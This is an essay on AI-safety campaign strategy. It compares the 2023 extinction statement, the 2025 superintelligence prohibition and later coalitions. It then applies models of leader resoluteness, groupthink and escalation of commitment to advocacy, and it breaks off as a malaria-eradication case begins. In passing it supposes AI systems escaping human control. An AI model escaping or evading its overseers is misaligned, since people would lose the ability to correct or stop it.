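Signing a public statement is much easier than holding back a profitable AI model, so lists of signers show how far people agree when agreeing requires little of them. Rivals with opposite aims could all sign the 2023 statement on extinction risk because it committed them to so little. The superintelligence statement of October 2025 is a stronger test of agreement because its signers called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

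### A danger and a prohibition

Signatories of the 2023 statement agreed that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", along with other large risks like pandemics and nuclear war. The whole statement is one sentence of 22 words. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement and had hundreds of signatures at the launch. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, professors from Chinese universities, and scientists who study pandemics and nuclear technology. Meta's leaders did not sign.

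The organisers kept the extinction statement short because, with a longer one, "people might object to small details", as Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, explained in Meyer (2023), *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had asked AI labs to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That letter has 31,810 signatures, according to the institute's *FLI Open Letters*, but OpenAI's Sam Altman didn't sign it and complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The extinction statement has even less nuance, but it doesn't ask anyone to pause. Meyer suspects that company heads liked it because it made their technology sound powerful and left them free to carry on.

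Even a bare warning did not win everyone's support. Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak had signed the pause letter but did not sign the warning. The linguist Emily Bender objected that people should worry about the harm companies already do in AI's name.

The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, also from the Future of Life Institute, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The text is only eight words longer than the 2023 statement, so length hardly explains the difference in who signed.

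Hinton and Bengio signed again. The signatories also included five Nobel laureates, Steve Bannon from the American right, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The statement had 32,214 signatures when Zvi Mowshowitz wrote about it soon after its launch, and the Future of Life Institute later reported 134,015. These totals are weak evidence that the 2025 statement has more support than the 2023 one, because the institute invited the general public to sign and added about 5,000 names from another group's petition.

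Tegmark personally invited the heads of the leading American AI companies to sign, but none did. They may have had reasons besides the wording, since their companies had much more money at stake than in 2023. The two letters from spring 2023 make a cleaner comparison because they came out only two months apart. Altman signed the one that proposed no policy after rejecting the one that did.

### Is it useful to know who favours racing?

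Tegmark doesn't regard the missing signatures as a failure. He divides the AI safety community into Camp A, which wants to race to superintelligence safely, and Camp B, which doesn't want anyone to race. People in Camp A usually argue that China or commercial competition means somebody will build it anyway, so their own company or country should be first. People in Camp B expect a race to end in tyranny, loss of control or extinction. People from both camps signed the 2023 statement, but the 2025 statement separated them, and Tegmark says one of its main goals was to make people aware of the difference. In his experience, even senior decision-makers think people are simply for AI or against it.

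This is useful information for a politician. A minister who hears a company head warn about extinction might assume that he wants development to stop, but after October 2025 the minister could check whether that was true.

The two camps are only a rough guide to anything beyond that, though. Tegmark finds that Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding standards like those for medicines. He places Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in Camp A, but by November 2026 Amodei was proposing a law that would let the government block risky training. Opinion among ordinary members of the field is also more varied. In a 39-vote poll that one user ran on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who work on AI safety post, 13% wanted nobody ever to build AI with general human-level ability, 26% wanted some kind of pause immediately, 21% wanted a pause triggered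 by a particular event or threshold, and 31% wanted other regulation. The sample is tiny, but people who would stop only under certain conditions don't clearly belong to either camp.

*Plan 1 and Plan 2* replies directly to Tegmark. Its author supports the 2025 statement and wants more people to sign it, but thinks it's a mistake to ask which side people are on. The paper argues that stopping the race by international agreement (Plan 1) is compatible with preparing for superintelligence in case the race continues (Plan 2), just as a town can build a flood barrier and also plan an evacuation. Someone who thinks an agreement is unlikely can still say in public that it would be good.

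The post also describes how the question could do harm. Some people work on Plan 2 because they sincerely think it has the better chance. They often belong to the same communities as people who want the status of building superintelligence first and have persuaded themselves that doing so is safest. Pressure to conform already makes the sincere group reluctant to endorse an agreement. If campaigners force them to choose a side, they may side with their colleagues, and the campaign would lose potential supporters.

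One commenter doubted that the sincere group is large. Another had talked to several of its members, found them sincere, and listed objections that people like them take seriously, such as that a long pause might become unstable or that the bureaucracy needed to enforce it might stifle useful work.

People who hold these objections think an agreement could do harm, so to them the two plans aren't compatible. The plans could also clash in practice. Some people working on Plan 2 hope that AI systems will do much of the AI safety research, and ControlAI's draft bill could make some of that work a crime under its clause on automated AI research. The author's argument is therefore stronger for a loosely worded agreement than for a strict ban.

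Nobody has measured whether Tegmark's question hardened anyone's position. If it did, that did not stop Amodei and more than 500 other Anthropic employees from signing something milder, *Pacing the Frontier*, nine months later.

### Leaving the definitions for later

The 2025 demand doesn't specify how governments would recognise superintelligence, how many scientists make a consensus, or who decides that the public has agreed. Tegmark defends this by comparing it to laws against child pornography, for which experts and legislators defined "child" and "pornography" only after people broadly agreed that there should be a ban. Organisers who insist on definitions first could lose supporters over details that don't matter until a government is willing to act.

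Campaigners who name one endgame can lose supporters over wording, even among people who agree with them. When campaigners asked researchers who had worked on AI safety, mostly outside the leading companies, to sign a statement supporting a ban, some who thought a ban was desirable still declined. One suggestion was to ask for "some kind of ban or pause", so that people could sign whether they expected it to be temporary or lasting.

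Tegmark's comparison supports his order of events, but it makes the remaining work look easier than it is. Legislators who disagreed about whether childhood ends at 16 or 18 still agreed about the clear cases. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, and supporters of a ban disagree about how early in its development the law should intervene, which is most of what legislators would have to decide.

Their interpretations already differ widely. Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, took the statement to mean roughly that nobody should do anything with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. He thought a reasonable version would have little effect on AI development in the near term. ControlAI's draft, by contrast, would criminalize research that leading companies already do. Both are fair readings of the same sentence, but only the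 second would immediately disrupt those companies' work.

Vagueness can also be a deliberate strategy. In *Ambiguity as Strategy in Organizational Communication* (1984), the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg argued that clearer communication is not always better. If leaders express a goal loosely, members can read their own aims into it and still feel part of the same enterprise, which he called "unified diversity". A loose goal also lets an organisation change direction without admitting to a reversal. But Eisenberg pointed out that people who speak vaguely can later deny having meant anything in particular, and that this tends to protect the already powerful.

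The 2023 statement brought critics and company heads together, but it also let the company heads warn about extinction without giving anything up. Eisenberg's paper is a theoretical argument, so it doesn't show how often ambiguity helps. In Carton and colleagues' work on hospitals and toy designers, vivid goals stopped helping when organisations surrounded them with many abstract values, which is a reason for caution. Ambiguity may help a movement recruit people who disagree, then make it harder for them to work together.

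It also makes support easy to exaggerate. In a poll that accompanied the 2025 statement, 64% of American adults agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development (Fortune, 2025). Tegmark announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone who didn't support the status quo, which would include people who want only ordinary regulation and people with no opinion.

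In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explained how people can cooperate without settling their disagreements. They may agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it. For example, citizens may all support free speech but disagree about whether it protects a particular insult. Or they may agree on an action but disagree about the reasons for it. One person may want to protect an endangered species because it could yield a medicine, and another because God made it. Sunstein was mainly interested in agreement on actions, since it lets judges decide cases together even if they would never share a philosophy.

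In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied his idea to the divide between people who work on AI's present harms and people who work on its long-term risks. They proposed that the two groups cooperate on selected policies that both want, each for its own reasons.

The 2025 statement leaves its signers' reasons open, so Bannon doesn't need to share Bengio's. But it is more like the agreement on free speech than the one on endangered species, because its supporters have accepted a principle and postponed decisions about how to apply it. *Pacing the Frontier* is closer to what Stix and Maas had in mind. Its signers want the same tools, whatever they hope to do with them, which may be why Amodei was willing to sign it.

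Both approaches postpone a dispute, but to different points. People who agree to develop tools for slowing AI down can work together until the tools exist, and only then have to decide whether to stop or proceed carefully. Those who agree to prohibit superintelligence have to face their differences as soon as somebody drafts a law, which is when they most need to stay united.

### Many demands or one opponent

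In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute tried to widen its support by adding demands in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). A coalition wrote the declaration's 33 principles over several workshops and approved them after meeting in New Orleans. One repeats the 2025 demand almost word for word. Others oppose AI monopolies and government bailouts, reject legal personhood for AI, require labels on AI-generated content that could pass for human work, and call for criminal penalties for some executives.

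The coalition is varied. *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America among the organisations. Individual supporters include Bannon, Bengio, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Meredith Whittaker of the Signal Foundation. The declaration's website displays the logos of about 40 organisations, including ControlAI and PauseAI.

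The list of 33 principles attracted signers, although by Hendrycks's reasoning in 2023 it should have put almost everyone off, since each principle is one more thing to object to. The signers agree only with the "spirit" of the principles, so nobody has to defend every one. Most groups can also find something they already want. A teachers' union can sign to protect children, and an actors' union can sign to protect jobs, without having thought much about superintelligence. In return, ControlAI gets their names beside the prohibition.

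It's hard to know what such a coalition would fight for. If Congress offered strong protection for children but no limit on superintelligence, a parents' group might reasonably celebrate, and ControlAI couldn't accuse the group of breaking a promise, because the declaration doesn't rank its demands. Politicians would also have an incentive to start with other demands, because the prohibition on superintelligence was at best the third most popular principle in the coalition's polling. The top two were that humanity must remain in control of AI (83%) and that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment to AI (77%).

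In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety instead united people against an opponent. In *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the centre published the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the signers say that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accuse it of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using a reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges. The statement had about 430 signers the day after publication, according to Frank (2026) in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, and more than 1,000 five days later, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, the centre's newsletter.

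Tegmark, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI and the founder of PauseAI US all signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Hendrycks as saying that the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything".

The wording helps them sign together. They accuse Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation", which someone who wants fewer rules could take to mean rules that burden Anthropic's competitors. But Constantin reports that the Center for AI Safety's own complaint is that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. A government could not satisfy both complaints, because that would require opposite changes to the law.

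Signers also object to different things about the company. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026) that he isn't sure whether it can be right to build a technology that threatens everyone because you expect to do it more safely than your competitors. But he thinks anyone who does this must do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it, and that Anthropic falls short. Someone who wants AI built as fast as possible presumably doesn't want those circumstances to change.

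The signers ask people to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power", but don't propose a law or say who should build advanced AI instead. The statement had no obvious effect on the share sale, which raised a record of more than $81 billion. It may have lost the centre support inside the company. Amodei signed an earlier statement from the centre in 2023, and 533 of the 1,134 signers of *Pacing the Frontier* were Anthropic employees. Some of them may agree with the criticism, but the centre will find it harder to ask for their help after calling their employer reckless.

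### Whose support does a precise demand lose?

A more specific goal doesn't always make a coalition smaller. The prohibition attracted a politically wider group than the warning did, and the most specific target, a single company, brought together people who want opposite futures. Support seems to depend more on who would have to give something up. Nobody has to give anything up to call extinction a priority. Under a prohibition on superintelligence, AI companies would have to give up a great deal, while most churches and unions would give up nothing. Unsurprisingly, the companies' leaders refused to sign. They could more easily support *Pacing the Frontier*, because having tools for slowing down doesn't oblige anyone to use them.

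The 2023 wording kept the company heads in the coalition but got very little from them, because they continued racing. Calling for a prohibition lost them but gained supporters across the political spectrum. The Center for AI Safety has since backed a looser request, Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, in which online creators with more than 300 million subscribers ask for "a global slowdown through international agreements". That could mean a permanent ban or a modest delay. A detailed bill, by contrast, would bind companies if it passed, but it gives politicians more to object to. Fewer Westminster politicians asked the prime minister to support Sobel's bill than had signed ControlAI's milder statement.

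Naming a ban is a reasonable way to build support for a law, even if it loses the support of company heads. A parliament can pass a law they oppose, so a campaign for legislation can do without their signatures if it has enough voters and lawmakers. But naming a ban is a poor way to begin negotiations between companies, because one capable developer that stays out could ruin a voluntary agreement.

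## Why does the commitment that unites people also make them slow to change course?

Politicians who support a campaign for a ban, and staff who spend years on it, expect it to keep asking for a ban. Its leaders may later see evidence that a different goal would be better. People have less reason to build their work around the ban if everyone knows the leaders would switch, but if the leaders would never switch, the campaign may put a lot of well-coordinated effort into the wrong goal.

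### A leader who might change her mind

Bolton, Brunnermeier and Veldkamp (2012), in *Leadership, Coordination and Corporate Culture*, study this trade-off with a mathematical model of an organisation that has one leader and a very large number of followers. It has four stages:

1. The leader sees some early evidence and announces a mission.
2. Each follower hears the mission, sees some private evidence, and acts.
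3. The leader receives new evidence and chooses the organisation's final course.
4. Everyone finds out how well the organisation has done.

Suppose the director of a campaign group announces that the group will work for an international ban on superintelligence. Her lawyer has heard that diplomats are losing interest in treaties and expects her to switch to national laws. Her chief researcher has seen good results from chip tracking and expects her to switch to that. So the lawyer writes clauses suited to a national bill, the researcher designs inspections suited to chip tracking, and their work doesn't fit together. Neither opposes the ban, but each is trying to be useful to the plan they expect the director to end up with.

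The director can't easily stop this by promising to stick with the ban. At the start she wants her staff to believe the promise, but they know that once they have done their work, she would do better to follow the new evidence. Economists call this a time-consistency problem, because the plan that is best to announce is no longer best when it is time to carry it out.

In the model, actions and courses are points on a line. The payoff to follower *i* is

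Πᵢ = −∫(aⱼ − ā)² dj − (aᵢ − c)² − (c − θ)²

Here aᵢ is the follower's action, ā is the average action of all followers, c is the leader's final course, and θ is the course that would suit the world best, which nobody knows for certain. Every term is a loss, so the best possible payoff is zero.

- The first term measures how far apart the followers are from one another. The integral averages this over all of them.
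- The second measures how far this follower's own work is from the final course.
- The third measures how far the final course is from the right one.

As a rough illustration, suppose three followers act at 3, 5 and 7, the final course is 5 and the right course is 6. Everyone loses about 2.7 from the first term and 1 from the third. The follower at 3 loses another 4 for being two steps from the final course. If all three had acted at 5, each would have lost only 1.

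Everyone suffers when followers spread out, but no single follower among thousands can do much about it. So each ignores the first term and acts on a best guess of c. These guesses differ because followers have different private evidence, and they spread out more than is good for the organisation.

Bolton and colleagues give Sony's Blu-ray disc as a real example. Engineers, software developers and shops each preferred to invest little in Blu-ray until they knew whether it would last, but it could succeed only if they all backed it. Howard Stringer, Sony's chief executive, had to appear unwavering to persuade them, which risked committing the company to a losing technology.

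### A little resoluteness and a lot of it

In this model, a resolute leader overestimates how reliable her early evidence is, so she gives new evidence too little weight and stays closer to the announced mission. Followers who know this can predict her course more easily, so they coordinate around the mission. But her final course is, on average, further from the right one.

Bolton and colleagues prove that some resoluteness helps whenever followers have some useful evidence of their own but don't know everything. They also work out the ideal amount. Let *p* be the true reliability of the leader's early evidence, *f* the reliability of each follower's evidence and *s* the reliability of the evidence that arrives later. (Reliability here means one divided by the variance, a standard measure of how widely errors spread.) The organisation does best if the leader treats her early evidence as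 if its reliability were

p + φ(1 − φ)s/2, where φ = p/(p + f)

The quantity φ(1 − φ) is largest, at one quarter, when the leader and the followers are equally well informed. A leader gains less from being resolute when followers know very little, because they follow the mission anyway, or when they know almost everything, because they agree with one another. The one-quarter maximum also means that the ideal exaggeration is never more than an eighth of the reliability of the later evidence.

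The table gives the organisation's average loss, calculated from their formulas, when the leader and followers start out equally well informed. Losses are scaled so that the loss under a leader who never changes course is 100.

| Leader | Later evidence equally reliable | Later evidence 16 times as reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Never changes course | 100 | 100 |
| Weighs all the evidence correctly | 73.5 | 47.9 |
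| Has the ideal resoluteness | 73.3 | 46.7 |

In the first column, the ideal leader treats her early evidence as 12.5% more reliable than it is, and does only slightly better than if she weighed it correctly. In the second, she treats it as three times as reliable as it is, which reduces the loss by less than 3% compared with weighing it correctly. Refusing to change course at all is far worse in both cases.

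The benefit is small partly because the unbiased leader in this model is already reluctant to abandon her followers. She chooses a course halfway between her best estimate of what they have done and what she now believes is right. In the first column, she gives early and late evidence equal weight when forming her beliefs, but gives the early evidence 71% of the weight when making her decision. Organisations that care more about coordination than the model assumes would gain from more resoluteness, and those that care more about being right would want less.

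It might seem better to hire an unbiased leader and penalise her for changing course. Bolton and colleagues show why such a contract wouldn't work. Once the followers have acted, the organisation also wants to follow the new evidence, so it would agree to cancel the penalty. Followers foresee this and ignore the contract. In an earlier version of the paper, *Leadership, Coordination and Mission-Driven Management* (2008), they consider a leader who stakes her reputation instead, as George H. W. Bush did when he promised "no new taxes". That can work, but a resolute leader still does better, because she seldom wants to break the promise and so pays less for having made it. (Bush agreed to raise taxes two years later.)

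The real-world evidence for the model is limited. Bolton and colleagues cite a study by Kaplan, Klebanov and Sorensen of candidates for chief executive in buyouts and venture capital deals. In that study, resoluteness and skill at execution were the strongest predictors of success. But investors in those companies could replace a chief executive who was stubbornly wrong, and a movement may have no one with that power over its leaders.

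### Followers who expect to be ignored

So far the new evidence has come from outside, but in practice much of it comes from staff, who are often the first to find out that a plan isn't working. In an extension of the model, the leader learns only by observing her followers' average action, with some noise.

If followers expect the leader to pay attention to their actions, they act partly on their own evidence, since they expect it to influence her final course. Their actions then reveal what they know, so she is right to pay attention. If they expect her to ignore them, each does best by following the announced mission exactly, since that will be the final course. She then learns nothing new from their actions and is right to ignore them. Both patterns are stable. Bolton and colleagues call the second "dictatorial", although the leader doesn't have to threaten or punish anyone.

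The listening pattern is fragile. If the leader and followers start out equally well informed and she judges her early evidence correctly, the pattern can exist only when the variance of the noise in what she sees is at most 1/48 of the variance of that evidence. If she believes the evidence is twice as reliable as it is, the limit falls to 1/96 of its true variance. Above the limit, only the dictatorial pattern remains. Resoluteness can therefore stop the flow of information, whereas in the simpler version it only makes the leader respond too little. Even when the listening pattern exists, resoluteness improves it only if the noise is very low. Otherwise, the organisation does better with a leader who trusts her early judgement too little.

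A leader's competence can have a similar effect. When followers know that her early evidence is excellent, they rely on her announcement instead of acting on their own information, so she may learn less than a less competent leader would. A group around a famous scientist might have this problem even if the scientist welcomes disagreement. Replacing the leader might not solve it, because followers who expect the next one to ignore them will keep hiding what they know.

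Real staff can also speak up, unlike the followers in the model. The model therefore overstates the problem in small groups where people talk every day. But speaking up takes effort and can damage a career, so a researcher who has seen her director dismiss three warnings may not raise a fourth.

### When commitment pays

In a simplified example, commitment to one goal adds 10 units of value through better coordination, but there is a chance *q* that another goal proves better by 40 units. A hedged group would switch to that goal, but a committed group would miss the gain. Commitment therefore loses 40*q* on average, so it is better than hedging only if 40*q* is less than 10, which means *q* must be below one quarter.

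Hedged groups don't always switch course, and committed groups sometimes do, so the average loss from commitment depends on how much more likely the hedged group is to switch. If it would switch 80% of the time and the committed group 30% of the time, the difference is 50 percentage points, and the average loss is half what it would be if hedged groups always switched and committed groups never did.

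| Gain from coordination | Advantage of the better goal | How much likelier a hedged group is to switch | Commitment pays while *q* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 100 points | 25% |
| 20 | 40 | 100 points | 50% |
| 10 | 100 | 100 points | 10% |
| 10 | 400 | 100 points | 2.5% |
| 10 | 40 | 50 points | 50% |
| 10 | 40 | 20 points | any value |
| 10 | 400 | 20 points | 12.5% |

Nobody can measure these quantities for AI, so we can't use the table to decide whether to commit. But an advocate of a single endgame may only need to show that committed people would notice a mistake nearly as often as anyone else, not that the goal is almost certainly right. A critic can accept that mistakes are unlikely and still object because a mistake would do so much harm. Evidence about how groups behave is mainly relevant to the third column.

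### What is left of groupthink

The best-known account of how united groups go wrong is groupthink, which the psychologist Irving Janis introduced in 1971. He argued that members of close groups want agreement so much that they suppress criticism and decide badly. His examples included America's failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He contrasted these with two decisions that turned out well, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis.

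*Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022) sets out Janis's explanation of how groupthink develops. A close group is at risk if it is cut off from outsiders, has a leader who pushes a preferred answer, lacks a methodical way of deciding, or consists of similar people, especially when the group is under stress. Its members then come to feel invulnerable and morally right, explain away warnings, keep doubts to themselves and put pressure on anyone who objects. Some appoint themselves "mindguards" and keep bad news from the group. As a result, the group considers few options, doesn't reconsider its first choice and makes no plan for failure.

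Janis built this account from cases whose outcomes he already knew. Silenced doubts are easy to find when a disaster followed, but similar doubts attract much less attention when the decision succeeded.

Experiments have given groupthink theory little support. Aldag describes one by Won-Woo Park, published in 2000, that tested 23 of the theory's predictions. Two held up, and seven others had significant results in the opposite direction. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, is more sympathetic to the theory, but his review of eleven laboratory studies also found hardly any support for the idea that closeness causes groupthink. In several of the studies, members of close groups censored themselves less than members of loose ones, perhaps because people find it easier to disagree with friends. He also cites an analysis of nine studies that found no overall link between closeness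 and the quality of decisions, though there were hints of harm in large groups whose members were close because they liked one another rather than because they were committed to the task.

Closeness may still harm a group's decisions under pressure. In *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues told some groups that a video of their discussion would be shown in training classes if they did badly. Close groups facing this threat made poor decisions, but so did loose groups that faced no threat. Threatened groups did better when they had a ready excuse for failure.

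The evidence against leaders who push their own answer is more consistent. In Esser's review, groups with such leaders usually discussed fewer facts and proposed fewer solutions. In an experiment by Carrie Leana, groups whose leaders stated a preference early tended to adopt it, but their members privately agreed with their group's decision less than members of other groups did. This is close to the dictatorial pattern in Bolton and colleagues' model, because members go along in public and the leader can't learn from the reservations they keep private.

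This evidence suggests that a movement considering a single endgame has less to fear from warm relations and a strong shared purpose than from respected people announcing the answer before others have said what they know. An organisation could hear everyone out before settling on a ban, but it would still need a way to hear from them afterwards.

### Staying with a failing plan

Escalation of commitment means continuing to invest in a course of action despite signs that it is failing. In 1976 Barry Staw asked 240 students to make financial decisions for a hypothetical company. Some chose which of two divisions would get $10 million, while others learned that another manager had already chosen. All of the students then saw how the divisions had performed and split another $20 million between the two divisions. Staw found that people gave the most to a failing division when they had chosen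 it themselves, and he concluded that they were trying to justify their first decision.

Later attempts to replicate this have had mixed results. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021) reports no sign of the effect among 365 participants, who put more money into the more promising division. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) found partial support with 400 participants. The table shows how much of the $20 million participants gave to the division that had received the earlier money.

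| Result of the first investment | Participant had chosen it | Another manager had chosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Success | $11.5 million | $9.0 million |
| Failure | $8.4 million | $7.0 million |

People favoured their own choice at least as much when it had succeeded as when it had failed. Even those who had chosen the failing division gave it less than half of the new money. They were somewhat slow to give up on it, which is a much milder fault than putting more and more money into a failing division.

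Other people's reactions may be a stronger reason to persist. In *Staying the Course* (2021), Dorison, Umphres and Lerner described a chief executive who had completed 90% of a product when a competitor launched a better one. Participants who read that he finished his product anyway rated him as more honest and more caring, though not significantly more able, than did those who read that he abandoned it. In a second experiment, participants could entrust money to someone who had supposedly made one of these choices. They handed over 60% of it if the person had persisted and 47% if the person had stopped.

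Persistence was a real but weak sign of a reliable partner. In a third experiment, people who chose to persist returned 35% of the money that others entrusted to them, compared with 31% for people who chose to stop. So a campaign leader who drops a failing demand may lose allies' trust even if dropping it is the right decision. A leader who understands this may keep making the demand for longer than the evidence warrants, even if she reads the evidence correctly.

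It's less clear whether people persist in order to impress others. Dorison and colleagues found that participants were no more likely to persist when others could see their choice. In *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*, participants did persist more when they believed a partner could see their decision, and also when it was the partner who had put in the effort. The tasks differed, and no participant had spent years asking the public to believe in something, so their behaviour is only a rough guide to how the leaders of a real campaign, such as the one to eradicate malaria, respond to bad news.

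### Agreeing too soon

A community can also settle on a wrong answer even when nobody in it is stubborn or afraid. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated scientists choosing between an established method and a new one that is slightly better. In each round, they use the method they believe is better, share their results with the colleagues they are connected to, and update their beliefs correctly.

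Suppose the new method is better but gives bad results at first. If every scientist sees those results, they may all go back to the old method, and nobody will run the tests that could correct the mistake. If each scientist hears from only a few others, some will keep testing the new method because they never saw the bad results. Zollman found that communities with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more likely to be right in the end.

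In a later paper, he showed that stubborn individuals can protect a well-connected community in the same way, because they keep testing what everyone else has abandoned. But if scientists are both stubborn and poorly connected, they may never agree. His results support resoluteness more than Bolton and colleagues' extension does. A field benefits from leaders who are slow to give up, provided that they are committed to different things and eventually do give up.

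The result depends heavily on the simulation's settings. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) varied them and found that sparse communication had a clear advantage only when the problem was hard, because the community was small, gathered little data or had to compare methods that were almost equally good. Otherwise, well-connected communities were about as accurate and reached the answer sooner. *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022), which simulates learning on a network built from records of real social contacts, also reports that results depend on such settings. In its simulations, communities agreed on the wrong answer in only a few runs, all with harder problems and with everyone connected to everyone. But when networks had split into separate pieces, some groups never heard the evidence that would have changed their minds, so isolating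 groups doesn't solve the problem either.

Pressure to conform can make a group even slower to change course. In the simulations in *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018), scientists who want to act like their neighbours can hold a false belief indefinitely, even though they share their data honestly. The same paper describes an earlier model of Zollman's in which conformity often helped, because each scientist started with independent evidence and joining the majority pooled that evidence.

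How much a larger group improves judgement depends on that independence. *Making better decisions in groups* explains that pooling judgements works because people's errors partly cancel out, and that they cancel less when people have similar backgrounds or have influenced one another. By the standard formula, if the correlation between any two people's errors is only 0.2, the average of 100 judgements is about as accurate as the average of five independent ones. Van den Steen expects a director to attract staff who share her beliefs, so she may have a large team but few independent opinions about whether the goal is right.

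Some evidence for this comes from *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018), which examines published claims about how drugs affect genes. When a claim came from a community where a few scientists had collaborated on several of the papers, those papers tended to draw on the same literature and methods, and later experiments were much less likely to confirm the claim. This wasn't a controlled experiment, so such communities may also have differed in other ways.

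Popularity can also make a goal look better than it is. *In no uncertain terms* (Ritter, Pritz and colleagues, 2023) re-examines an experiment in which players had to work out which of four leaders was the most profitable to follow. When each player's reward was multiplied by the number of players who had followed the same leader, groups more often settled on a worse one. Ritter and colleagues point out that these players couldn't tell whether a high reward came from a good leader or from having many fellow followers. In new experiments with a small fixed bonus for sticking together, groups found the best option with or without the bonus, though the task was probably too easy to reveal any harm. Campaigners who judge a goal by its signatures and donations face a similar problem, because much of that success comes from other people having chosen the goal too.

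### How well does this fit AI strategy?

Bolton and colleagues' model fits a single campaign group much better than it fits the whole field. A group's director can choose its final course, but nobody can choose one for everyone who works on AI risk. If ControlAI dropped its demand for a ban, PauseAI could keep asking for a pause. A researcher whose director ignores her can publish her doubts or move to another group.

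A shared goal could also be harder to change without a leader. If most groups had built their work around a ban, the first to abandon it would risk losing allies and donors, even if many others privately wanted to do the same. In the model, the leader can redirect everyone with one decision. Without a leader, people would have to coordinate their change of mind, perhaps with conditional offers like those Tegmark invited from company employees.

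A large funder is the nearest thing to the leader in the model. Groups do their work first, and the funder then decides which work continues. If applicants expect a funder to reject anything that conflicts with its preferred endgame, they will propose projects that fit. The funder may then take the field's apparent agreement as confirmation.

The right amount of conformity also depends on the work. In a related model, Matsuno's *Conformity and Leadership in Organizations* (2025) shows that an organisation should encourage people to follow the leader when their tasks are worth more if they fit together, and to differ when their tasks can replace one another. His example of the second case is a university, which wouldn't want all its researchers to work on the same topic. By this reasoning, people who draft a treaty and people who design its inspections should follow one plan, while people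 looking for ways to make AI safe should try different approaches, because ten teams pursuing the same idea would achieve little more than one team. The field does both kinds of work, so no single level of unity would suit all of it.

Evidence about AI also arrives quickly. In October 2025, Tegmark placed Dario Amodei among the people who want to race, and within a year Amodei was calling for a slowdown. Groups that saw the AI companies as opponents had to decide whether this made him an ally. The model includes only one round of new evidence. With many rounds, followers would have more changes of course to fear, which gives leaders a reason to be steady, but an outdated goal would also do more damage. When later evidence is far better than early evidence, as in the second column of the table of leaders' losses, the loss more than doubles if leaders never update.

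AI endgames also can't all be arranged along a single scale. The leader in the model can respond to new evidence by moving slightly away from her mission, and her followers' work remains nearly as useful. A campaign can sometimes do the same, for example by asking for a longer or shorter halt. But there is no halfway point between a moratorium and a single AI system that polices everyone else. Because switching from one to the other is all-or-nothing and would waste a lot of work, leaders are likely to put it off.

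Zollman's model seems to fit better. The field is fairly small, useful data is scarce, and experts who see the same evidence disagree about which approach is best. Early agreement is risky under roughly these conditions. If everyone worked for a ban, nobody would find out how far defensive technologies could go, and people might abandon them after one disappointing attempt. But the model assumes that scientists can test a method as often as they like, and nobody can run a hundred trials of superintelligence and count how many go well. Pursuing several endgames would therefore produce much less evidence about them than the model suggests.

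Some errors would also be permanent, whereas in Bolton and colleagues' model errors in either direction do equal harm. A government can lift an unnecessary ban, although people would have lost whatever benefits the technology could have brought during the delay, but nobody could recall a superintelligence that had escaped human control. Committing to a temporary halt is therefore safer than committing to building superintelligence first, because a group that changes its mind about the halt still has the other options. The same reasoning counts against a halt enforced by a world authority so powerful that nobody could later dissolve it.

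An advocate of unity can argue that failing to coordinate in time might be just as permanent. If reaching an agreement before anyone builds a superintelligence requires a united field, the gain from coordination in the simplified example is closer to 400 units, not 10. Two people could then agree about groupthink and resolute leaders but still disagree about whether to commit, because one thinks disunity is more likely to cause a catastrophe and the other fears that a united movement would pursue the wrong goal.

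## What happened when committed groups met contrary evidence?

The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinated the Global Malaria Eradication Programme from 1955 to 1969. Governments had much more at stake in it than students in a laboratory, who lose a few euros if they stay too long with a bad plan. The programme had one goal, to wipe out malaria, and relied almost entirely on one method. It provides evidence for both sides of the dispute, because the goal quickly won money and political support, but the people in charge were slow to react when the method ran into problems.

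### How malaria eradication won its support

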